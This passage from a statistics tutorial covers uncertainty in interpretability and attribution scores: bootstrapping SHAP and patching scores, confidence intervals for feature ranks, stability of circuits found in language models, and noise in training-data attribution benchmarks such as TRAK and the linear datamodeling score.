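Fang and Santos propose an alternative that keeps replicates at full size. For the absolute value of a mean, the analyst sets a threshold that shrinks more slowly than the standard error. If |x̄| is below the threshold, the procedure treats μ as zero and uses |x̄* − x̄| as the replicate's error. Otherwise, it uses the signed error. The analyst has to choose the threshold instead of m.

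### Which measures are safe to bootstrap

A measure is safe to bootstrap directly if it is an average of unbiased scores over independent units, or a smooth function of such averages with a nonzero slope at their true values. The sample must also be large enough for the ordinary methods to work.

| Measure | Safe to bootstrap directly? | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean patching score, or permutation importance of a fixed model | Yes | |
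| Mean absolute or squared SHAP of a fixed model, computed exactly | Yes | |
| Mean absolute or squared SHAP of a fixed model, computed by sampling | Only if the sampling noise is small | Compute more; for squares, multiply independent estimates |
| Absolute value of a mean score | Not near zero | Bootstrap the signed mean, then take absolute values |
| Shapley share of R² | Not near zero | Use the normal interval, which is conservative at zero |
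| Largest of several mean scores | Not if the top scores nearly tie | Use a method designed for ties |
| Mean absolute or squared SHAP in the population | No | Use the de-biased score |

An analyst can check a measure by adding a column of random numbers to the data, retraining the model and computing the interval for that column. If the interval lies well above zero, similar values for real features are not evidence that those features matter.

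## Rankings, top-k sets and circuits

Many people who compute attribution scores use only the ranking, or only the top few features. The ranking can change even when the scores barely do. Suppose two features have true importances of 0.40 and 0.38, and the standard error of the difference between their estimates is 0.05. The estimates will be in the wrong order in 34% of samples. If these features rank fifth and sixth, a top-five list will include the wrong one about a third of the time.

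In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini ranked seven features of a bicycle-rental model by mean absolute SHAP value in each of 1,000 independent samples of 50 inputs. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%. The two differ only in whether "working day" or "month" comes fourth.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If the scores are independent and each has standard error s, the intervals separate only when the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 · s, so a difference of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. Readers often take overlap to mean that the scores are indistinguishable, which amounts to testing at the 0.6% level.

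Scores computed on the same inputs are usually positively correlated, which makes the rule that their intervals must not overlap even stricter. Scores with separate intervals differ significantly, since the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors, but scores with overlapping intervals may or may not differ significantly.

The remedy is to bootstrap the paired difference, as in the earlier example of two components scored on the same ten prompts. With more than two components, the analyst also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

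### Intervals for ranks

Percentile intervals for ranks can have coverage far below the intended level. They are computed by ranking the features in every replicate and taking percentiles of each feature's rank. Suppose 100 features have nearly equal true effects and one is slightly ahead. Only one feature comes first in each replicate, so at most 40 can come first in 2.5% or more of the replicates, and only those 40 get a 95% interval that includes first place. The true leader is hardly more likely than the others to be among them, so its interval misses its true rank about 60% of the time or more. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, these intervals also fell short of the intended coverage in some settings.

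Their own method works from a table with one row per input and one column per feature.

1. For each pair of features, subtract one column from the other and run a one-sided paired t-test in each direction. With p features there are p(p − 1) tests.
2. Correct the p-values for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on.
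3. Count the features that score significantly higher than feature j. The best possible rank of j is one more than that count.
4. Count the features that score significantly lower. The worst possible rank of j is p minus that count.

Step 2 keeps the probability of even one false comparison below a chosen level, say 5%. If every comparison is correct, each feature has at least as many features above and below it as the comparisons found, so its true rank lies in its interval. This means all the intervals contain the true ranks simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so the analyst can choose which features to discuss after seeing the results. The intervals also give a top-k set, made up of every feature whose best possible rank is k or better. This set contains the whole true top k with probability at least 95%, but it may have more than k members.

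The correction can greatly reduce the power to order components. The difference between the two patching components has a t-statistic of 3.87 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0019. Ten components require 90 one-sided tests, of which at most 45 can reject, so Holm's method multiplies this p-value by at least 46. The adjusted p-value is at least 0.087, so the order of the two components is no longer established at the 5% level.

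In 486 simulated settings, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals had almost 100% coverage against a nominal 90%. The intervals are therefore wider than necessary, though the coverage guarantee can still fail when importance values have an extremely long tail. Wide intervals are sometimes appropriate, as in one dataset with 118 features, where 31 had an importance of exactly zero and each of these got an interval spanning all 31 of the lowest ranks.

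The rows of the table can be retrained models instead of inputs. Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests, each on 3,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and ranked the features by permutation importance. With ten forests, some ranks remained uncertain. (RoSHAP, by contrast, includes the variation between refits in the score it ranks.) If all the forests learn from resamples of one dataset, training more of them narrows the intervals around the average ranking for that dataset but does not add information about the population.

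### Verifying the top of the list

Comparing every pair of features is unnecessary if only the top of the ranking matters. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) test, without correcting for multiple comparisons, whether the highest-ranked features are correct.

Take the feature with the highest score, x₁, and a rival with score xⱼ, and let both have standard error s. Let m be the midpoint between the two scores, and let c be the larger of m and the highest score among the remaining features. The p-value against this rival is

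p = [1 − Φ((x₁ − m) / (s/√2))] / [1 − Φ((c − m) / (s/√2))]

The denominator accounts for the analyst having picked this feature because it came first. If no third score lies above the midpoint, the denominator is ½ and p is the ordinary two-sided p-value for the difference. The winner passes if its largest p-value over all rivals is below the chosen level.

With scores of 10, 7 and 6.5 and a standard error of 1, the winner's p-values against the other two are 0.034 and 0.013, so it passes at the 5% level. Holm's method on all six one-sided comparisons would not confirm the winner, because it multiplies the one-sided p-value against the runner-up, 0.017, by 5 to give 0.085.

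To verify an ordering, the analyst repeats the test for second place, third place and so on, and stops at the first failure. The ranks that passed are all correct with probability at least 95%. To verify a top-k set, the analyst fixes k in advance, and each member must pass the test against every feature outside the set.

When the error comes from sampling coalitions, the software could keep sampling until the set passes, but testing repeatedly and stopping at the first success raises the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this with either Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid when results are checked repeatedly, or an algorithm that calculates how many more samples the ambiguous pairs need. On census data about income, the second algorithm returned more stable top-five lists than ordinary Shapley sampling with the same amount of computation. Features with exactly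 equal importance will never pass, however long the software runs.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are unbiased, normal and independent, with known variances. Independence holds when the software samples separate coalitions for each feature. KernelSHAP violates it mildly, and Goldwasser and Hooker found the tests valid and somewhat conservative in their experiments. Averages over shared inputs can violate it severely, so paired tests are a better choice for them. For the two patching components, assuming independence would make the standard error of the difference almost seven times too large.

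### From edge scores to circuits

Researchers who study the internals of language models often want a set of parts instead of a ranking. A circuit is a set of connections, or edges, between a model's components that together account for some behaviour. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges to choose from.

To score an edge on one pair of prompts, let a be the activation it carries on one prompt, a + δ the activation on the other, and M the metric that measures the output. The exact patching effect is

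Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and the gradient approximation, known as attribution patching, is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

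Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits depend on the prompts used to find them. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and to continue a date range with a later year. They searched for circuits on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two.

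| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Name, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Name, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Name, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
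| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold of 0.8 for a stable circuit, and the bootstrap average is well below it. The averages cover different combinations, but on the five combinations with all three figures, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 on verbs is weak evidence of stability because that circuit has only one edge.

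### The gap between 0.561 and 0.790

Méloux and colleagues conclude from the bootstrap figure that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of prompts. But the circuits change more under bootstrap resampling than with newly generated datasets. This is odd because a resample only repeats some prompts and drops others, which is a smaller change than generating a new dataset.

Neither the repeated prompts nor the hard cut-off explains it. Repeating prompts gives a bootstrap mean the right variance, and the difference between two replicates varies about as much as the difference between two new datasets of the same size. If an edge's true score is exactly at the cut-off, two new datasets lead to the same decision about including it half the time. Two bootstrap replicates lead to the same decision two thirds of the time, because both contain the original dataset's error, which gives their distances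 from the cut-off a correlation of ½. For average scores with a fixed cut-off, the bootstrap should therefore make circuits look slightly more stable than they are.

Something else must differ between the two experiments. Méloux and colleagues do not report the sizes of the original and generated datasets, so the number of prompts could differ, and larger datasets would give more stable circuits. The source of the prompts certainly differs for the name task, where the original dataset comes from one earlier paper and the generator from another. The circuits' error rates, meaning how often a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's, show that the source matters. For Llama on the name task, the error rate was 0.65 on the original dataset and 0.66 under the bootstrap, but 0.15 on the new datasets.

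The verb task appears to use one generator throughout, and its gaps for the two Llama models are only 0.14 and 0.08. Even these gaps could arise if the generator uses its nouns or templates in fixed proportions, because new datasets would then vary less than independent samples do. So 0.561 is poor evidence of how much a circuit would change with a new sample of prompts. A fair test would draw datasets of the same size from one large pool and compare them with bootstrap replicates of a single draw.

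Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, carried out the first half of such a test. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the four circuits. EAP-IG still produced noticeably different circuits, partly because it gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two inputs, even steps where the activation hardly moves. Suppose an activation moves by 0.1 while the gradient is 5, then by 0.9 while the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1.0 by the average gradient of 2.5 and gets 2.5, but the movement changed the output by only 0.5. Weighting each gradient by the movement during its step gives 0.5. In the experiments, circuits from this score were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

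### How much of the instability comes from the cut-off

The average scores are much more stable than the circuits. With 100 independent prompts, the typical error of an exact patching score is about 5% of its mean, as calculated earlier. An edge whose true score is 20% above the cut-off drops out of fewer than 0.1% of circuits, while an edge 3% above it drops out of 28%. Only edges close to the cut-off are unstable, but a typical circuit search has many such edges. For gradient scores, the range around the cut-off in which edges are unstable is often at least twice as wide.

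The Jaccard index then magnifies the changes, because each swapped edge shrinks the overlap and enlarges the union. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges, and at 0.790 they share 88%. The effect is strongest in small circuits, and most of those in this study have at most 33 edges. Llama's circuit for the name task has seven, so swapping one gives an index of 6/8 = 0.75, below the proposed bar of 0.8. A circuit needs at least nine edges to pass with one swap, so a single bar for all sizes makes little sense.

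Differences in size also lower the index. A ten-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 17-edge circuit has an index of only 0.59, although the two do not contradict each other. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on post-training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, reports a median index of 0.53 between circuits from different random seeds on a name-completion task. Yet the larger circuit typically contained 93% of the smaller one's edges, and the index was 205 times what random sets of the same sizes would give.

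Keeping every edge's score avoids the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls the full set of scores a soft circuit and compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their edge scores. But most of a model's edges have scores near zero, so their ranks are largely noise and can dominate the correlation.

Another option is to report how often each edge is selected. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 GPT-2 circuits, found while varying several analysis settings at once. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. These frequencies are more informative than any single circuit, but they are not probabilities that an edge belongs to the true circuit, because bootstrap replicates share the original sample's error.

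Whether unstable membership matters depends on what the researcher does with the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Between two independent draws of examples, the circuits' edges had Jaccard indices of 0.77 and 0.58 on two tasks, while the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector is an average over the features in the circuit, so swapping a few borderline edges changes it little. Unstable membership can do more damage to a claim that one particular edge carries out a step of the computation, because no averaging reduces its effect.

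### One task, several circuits

Using more prompts generally makes circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that stability increased steadily with dataset size in vision transformers. But a larger dataset cannot produce a single correct circuit if the model uses different circuits for different prompts.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from the verb task. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over both groups therefore produces a mixed circuit whose components depend on the proportion of each template, and a bootstrap that resamples single prompts changes those proportions at random. Researchers should search for circuits separately in each template, or resample whole templates if they want to generalise to other templates.

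This result also casts doubt on 0.799 as a general guide for paraphrases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from variants of the same task, keeping the top 5% of edges. The mean Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.66 for every task and model. Much of the difference is probably due to how far a paraphrase departs from the original wording.

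### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Bootstrapping a gradient score does not reveal its bias, because every replicate uses the same approximation.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error for attention heads and other components by comparing gradient scores with exact patching. The error comes from curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, then

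Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

For example, if M(a) = a² and the activation goes from 1 to 2, the exact effect is 3 and the gradient estimate is 2. The difference of 1 is the second-order term. In a language model, most of the curvature arises in the layers after the patched component, so the shape of the component's own activation function does not predict the size of the error.

The second-order term requires one extra backward pass. One can also split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

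| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

These errors are several times the 5% sampling error from 100 prompts. The correction does not always help. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error, and on factual recall most of the error remained even after five steps.

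Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th on the name task by its exact effect but 27th by its gradient score, which is too small by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who keeps the top 20 heads by gradient score would miss it, and a bootstrap could make them very confident that it does not belong. With one correction, the head rises to 12th.

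Zhang and Wang also propose treating a second-order term that is large relative to the gradient score as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio identified 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flags were false alarms. The ratio for the missed head in GPT-2 was 1.32.

Resampling becomes useful again once some exact effects are available. A researcher can run exact patching on a random subset of the prompts, for the selected components and those just below the cut-off, then bootstrap the paired difference between exact and approximate scores. Zhang and Wang similarly use paired bootstraps over prompts to test whether one approximation has a smaller error than another.

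### Resampling to build a null distribution

Resampling can also show what scores look like when the input has no signal. Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, do this for vision transformers, whose attention scores are almost never zero even for irrelevant parts of an image. They create an image without structure by drawing the real image's pixels with replacement, or by drawing new pixels from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance in each colour channel. The attention scores of this image form a null distribution, and the p-value of a patch in the real image is the share of null scores that exceed the patch's score. Patches with large p-values get a score of zero.

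One scrambled image is usually enough, because it gives a null score for every patch. The p-value measures whether a patch attracts more attention than noise would, not how precisely the attention score is estimated or whether the patch affects the prediction.

To test the method, Chung and Laletin inserted squares of random noise into real images and checked whether it removed the attention on those squares. They kept only images in which the square's average score was within one standard deviation of the null mean. The test therefore does not show how well the method works when noise inside a real image attracts more attention than noise on its own.

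## Attribution to training examples: noise from data subsets and training runs

When an analyst resamples prompts or patients, the list of features or components being scored stays the same. In attribution to training examples, the examples being scored are also the data being resampled. An ordinary bootstrap draw omits about 37% of them, so they have no score in that replicate. Another 26% appear more than once, and if the score is the effect of deletion, deleting one copy changes little because another remains.

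The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every example, but an example's effect is roughly proportional to its weight. That weight has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the score would vary by about 100% between replicates even if nothing else affected it. One solution is to fix the weight of the example of interest and randomise only the others. The interval then describes how much the example's effect depends on the rest of the data, but every example needs its own set of refits.

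Two training runs on identical data also give different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this for language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources of noise, but fixing either one seems to leave most of the noise.

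Nguyen and colleagues found that this noise is often larger than the effect of a single example. Suppose deleting one example shifts the average loss on a test input by 0.05 standard deviations of the variation between runs. This shift would equal two standard errors only after 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore argues that a poor match with single deletions does not necessarily mean the attribution method is poor.

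### Half-size subsets in TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the effects of deletion without retraining for each example. They train K models, each on a random half of the data, and treat each network as linear in its parameters near the trained values. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, where a formula approximates the effect of example i on the output for a test input z:

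τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

φᵢ and φ(z) are the gradients of the model's output on training example i and test input z, compressed to several thousand numbers by a random projection. The matrix Φ stacks the φᵢ of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to example i's correct label. An example scores high if its gradient resembles the test input's and the model has not fitted it well. TRAK averages over the K models and, on some datasets, sets small scores to zero.

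Unlike a bootstrap draw, a half-size subset contains no artificial copies. It also handles real duplicates better, which is one reason Park and colleagues use it. Suppose the training data contain two identical photographs, and a model's output on a test image rises by 1 if it has trained on at least one of them. Deleting just one photograph from the full dataset has no effect. Adding one to a random half of the data raises the output only if the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each photograph gets a score of 0.5. The score therefore estimates the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the data, which can differ from the effect of deleting it from the full dataset.

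Averaging over K models reduces the error from the choice of subsets, training seeds and random projections. An analyst can estimate the remaining error by resampling the K models with replacement. Each replicate must average 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately and then multiply the two averages, as TRAK does. The resulting standard error tends to zero as K grows. As with forests trained on resamples of one dataset, it measures uncertainty in the average over models trained on this dataset and does not include how much the score would change with a new dataset.

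The spread between individual models is closer to a bootstrap standard error, because averages over half-size subsets have the right spread. But it also includes each model's seed and projection noise, so it overstates the error of a score averaged over many models.

Using more models does not correct the approximations in the formula either. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear approximation and the projection can cause substantial errors, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of examples, though it still separates highly influential examples from weak ones. The paper's main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large neural networks.

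### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues test attribution scores on large groups of examples, whose effects are easier to detect than those of single examples. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes four steps to compute and builds on *Datamodels* (2022), which predicts a model's outputs from the list of examples in its training set.

1. Draw M random subsets, each with half of the training examples.
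2. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on a test input.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged outputs, then average this correlation over many test inputs.

Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, five seeds per subset and 2,000 test inputs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, TRAK with 20 models had an LDS of 0.271. Resampling the subsets gave a 95% bootstrap interval of about 0.267 to 0.275.

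*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up scores loses joint effects, which may explain part of the gap between 0.271 and 1. Suppose four groups of examples form two pairs, and a model succeeds only if it trains on one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups get the same score, so every subset of two groups gets the same prediction. But the model succeeds with only four of the six possible subsets.

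### How training noise shrinks the score

Another part of the gap comes from noise in the retrained models. Let F(S) be the output that models trained on subset S would give on average over all seeds, and let σ_F² be its variance across subsets. Let σ_ε² be the variance between seeds on the same subset. The average over R seeds is F(S) plus noise with variance σ_ε²/R. This noise is independent of the predictions g(S), so it leaves the covariance unchanged and raises only the variance:

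Cov(g, F + noise) = Cov(g, F)

Var(F + noise) = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², the ratio of noise to signal,

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. The number of subsets does not appear in the formula, so drawing more of them does not remove the shrinkage.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated λ for an image classifier and two language models. The table gives the median λ over test inputs and the factor by which noise multiplies the correlation.

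| Dataset and model | λ | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the training seed causes over three times as much variance in the output as the choice of which half of the data to train on. The language models are probably less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained model, whereas the image classifier starts from random weights.

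For TRAK on CIFAR-10, λ = 3.43 and R = 5, so the divisor is √(1 + 0.686) = 1.298 and the LDS without training noise is about 0.271 × 1.298 = 0.35. The published interval has an upper end of only 0.275 because every bootstrap replicate contains the same shrinkage. The corrected value is approximate because it applies the median λ to all images. The formula is for ordinary correlations, while the LDS uses ranks, but converting between the two under a normal approximation changes the answer by less than 0.001.

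The shrinkage is the same for every attribution method, so it does not bias the ranking of methods within one benchmark. Scores from different benchmarks are harder to compare because the number of models trained per subset varies. *dattri* (2024) trains one model on each of 50 subsets, while *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) trains three on each of 64. With one model per subset, TRAK's score of 0.271 would fall to about 0.17.

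Estimating λ takes at least two seeds per subset. The variance between seeds on the same subset estimates σ_ε², and subtracting σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs leaves σ_F². Using two seeds, Vary and colleagues estimated the usual five-seed LDS to the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. For the same number of subsets, using two seeds instead of five would reduce retrainings by a factor of 2.5. On CIFAR-10, estimates of the LDS without training noise had much less bias with two seeds and the correction than with 20 seeds and no correction.

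The correction is less reliable for very noisy inputs, where the estimate of σ_F² can be near zero or negative. Vary and colleagues therefore keep the estimate at or above a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this rule leaves some shrinkage uncorrected wherever λ exceeds 6, as it probably does for some CIFAR-10 images, given a median of 3.43. The estimate of λ also has sampling error, so a bootstrap interval for the corrected LDS should resample whole subsets, each with all its seeds, and estimate λ again in every replicate.

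Noise in the attribution scores also lowers the LDS, but in this case the lower score reflects worse predictions. Averaging attributions over more models improves those predictions. Averaging over more retrained models in the evaluation only makes the LDS a more accurate measure of them.

### Bias from too few subsets

Rank correlations have a further bias in small samples. If ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings, the expected value of the sample correlation is

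ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

For weak correlations in normal data, τ is about two thirds of ρ, so the LDS is too low by a share of about 1/(M + 1). That is 1% with 100 subsets, 3% with 32 and 20% with four. The bias matters because averaging over 2,000 test inputs removes much of the random error but none of the bias. An unbiased estimate, where the hats mark sample values, is

[(M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂] / (M − 2)

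Vary and colleagues found that a version of this correction made LDS estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96. With the correction, estimates from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2%. The comparison used 40 seeds per subset, so four subsets still required 160 trained models, although a test with five seeds showed similar gains. They measured error against the LDS on the full collection of 300 subsets, from which they drew the smaller sets, so the errors do not include variation from the choice of those 300.

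### Making the distribution over runs the target

TRAK and the LDS treat variation between runs as noise and average it out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead considers how training examples affect the whole distribution of outputs over runs. An example's influence can then be the change in the mean or variance of the output, or a distance between the distributions with and without the example. In a small regression problem, deleting one point shifted the mean prediction most. Deleting its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, which a score based on means would not detect. The ordinary LDS measures only how well a method ranks effects on the mean.

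To avoid retraining, the method takes several trained models and adds the approximate effect of the deletion to each, for example using the influence-function shortcut described earlier. Each run is then compared with itself, so most of the noise between runs cancels from the estimated shift in the mean. The bootstrap should resample training runs. Estimating changes in variance takes more runs, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about 24%, even for normal data.

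### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) argues that mean effects are not enough to determine which of two examples matters more. Suppose deleting example A always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting example B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The mean effects are equal, but deleting A is the better choice for someone who trains once, and deleting B is better for someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

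They define influence by how easily a test can distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. For a test with false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

If the outputs are normal and deletion shifts only their mean, μ is the shift divided by the standard deviation between runs. With μ = 1, a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects the deletion 26% of the time. A single μ describes every such test only in this normal case. Panda and colleagues justify assuming normality with a limit theorem for training that consists of many similar steps, but example B does not fit this assumption because its effect is rare and large.

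Measuring μ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times, so f-INE collects its samples within one run and uses an auxiliary model to make them less dependent on each other. At successive checkpoints, it compares the test input's gradient with the gradients of a batch that includes the training example and a batch that does not. These comparisons give two sets of values, and f-INE takes the μ of largest magnitude over all thresholds for separating them.

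Panda and colleagues added biased instructions about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of examples by f-INE contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Across three seeds, the average coefficient of variation of f-INE's scores was also 64% lower. This lower variation is weaker evidence than the detection rate because choosing the largest μ pushes scores away from zero even for examples with no effect, which alone can lower the coefficient of variation. Randomly swapping the "with" and "without" labels would show how large μ gets by chance. Variation between checkpoints of one run may also differ from variation between separate runs.

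### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a posterior distribution over the model's parameters, with a penalty that keeps it close to the trained values. Put a weight on the loss ℓᵢ of training example i, and differentiate the posterior average of the test loss ℓ_z with respect to that weight. The result is

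influence of i on z = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_z)

If parameter values that fit example i well also tend to fit the test input well, giving i more weight lowers the test loss. The formula avoids inverting the Hessian. Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance between these losses by running noisy gradient descent around the trained model and recording the losses.

This is a different method from the Bayesian bootstrap, as the ten patching scores illustrate. With the loss ½(xᵢ − θ)² and a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean 0.40 and variance 1/10. The influence of score xᵢ on θ is

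−Cov(½(xᵢ − θ)², θ) = (xᵢ − 0.40)/10

so the first prompt, with a score of 0.9, has an influence of 0.05. That number is an attribution score, not an interval. The Bayesian bootstrap randomises the weights on the data and refits θ each time, whereas the Bayesian influence function keeps the data weights fixed and randomises the parameters. Their spreads differ too. The posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.316, compared with 0.113 from the Bayesian bootstrap, because this loss assumes that the scores have a variance of 1 when it is actually about 0.14.

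The influences can still give the right sampling error. Each one equals the corresponding value from the influence-function shortcut divided by n, so their squares again sum to the ordinary bootstrap's variance of 0.014. Statisticians call this approach the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife, and Kreer and colleagues note that it uses the same covariance formula.

Bayesian influence functions had about the same LDS on CIFAR-10 as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions, and a slightly higher LDS on smaller datasets. They did worse on a small fine-tuned language model, where sampling from the posterior was harder. Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole image experiment five times with new seeds, so their error bars include variation in the attributions that resampling subsets would omit. The scores also depend on the strength of the penalty and the spread of the posterior,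 so changing these settings changes the quantity being estimated. The posterior covers only the neighbourhood of one trained model, so measuring variation between runs still requires repeating the calculation on several models.

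## How many examples, replicates and training runs are enough

The sample size needed depends on the question. Forty prompts may be enough to show that a component's average effect is positive, but measuring that effect to within 10% can take several hundred, and ranking two similar components correctly can take thousands. Replicates and training runs need separate calculations because they reduce different errors.

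### Measuring one score

A 95% interval for an average score extends 1.96σ/√n to each side, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across units. If the analyst wants that distance to be at most a share r of the mean, solving for n gives

n = (1.96 · CV / r)²

| CV | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |
| 2 | 385 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

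Méloux and colleagues often found a CV of about 0.5 for exact patching scores and above 1 for gradient scores, so gradient scores need at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

A relative margin is unsuitable for a score near zero, because the CV grows without limit as the score approaches zero. The analyst should instead choose an absolute margin h and use n = (1.96σ/h)². With σ = 0.40, a margin of 0.05 requires 246 units.

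Establishing only the sign of the mean takes far fewer units than measuring its size. Suppose the true mean is 0.08 and σ is 0.40, so the CV is 5. With 97 units, the true mean is 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the 95% interval excludes zero in only about half of all samples. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, the true mean has to be 2.80 standard errors above zero (1.96 + 0.84). This gives n = 7.85 · CV², or 197 units. Measuring the same mean to within 10% would take about 9,600.

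Sometimes each unit's score is itself noisy, as when software samples the coalitions for a SHAP value. Averaging K repeats per unit reduces this noise, and the variance of the overall mean becomes (τ² + s²/K)/n, where τ² is the variance between units and s² the noise in one computation. In an example by Miller, s² is twice τ². Two repeats then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If inputs are plentiful and the total number of computations is fixed, one computation on each of many inputs is best. (Absolute and squared scores are an exception, because noise biases them.)

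### Comparing two scores or many

To put two scores in order, the analyst needs the standard deviation of their paired difference, σ_d, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. For an 80% chance of a significant result,

n = 7.85 · σ_d² / δ²

Suppose two components each have σ = 0.40 and their scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts. Then σ_d² is 0.16, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 503 prompts. Scoring the components on separate prompts would take 1,005 prompts for each.

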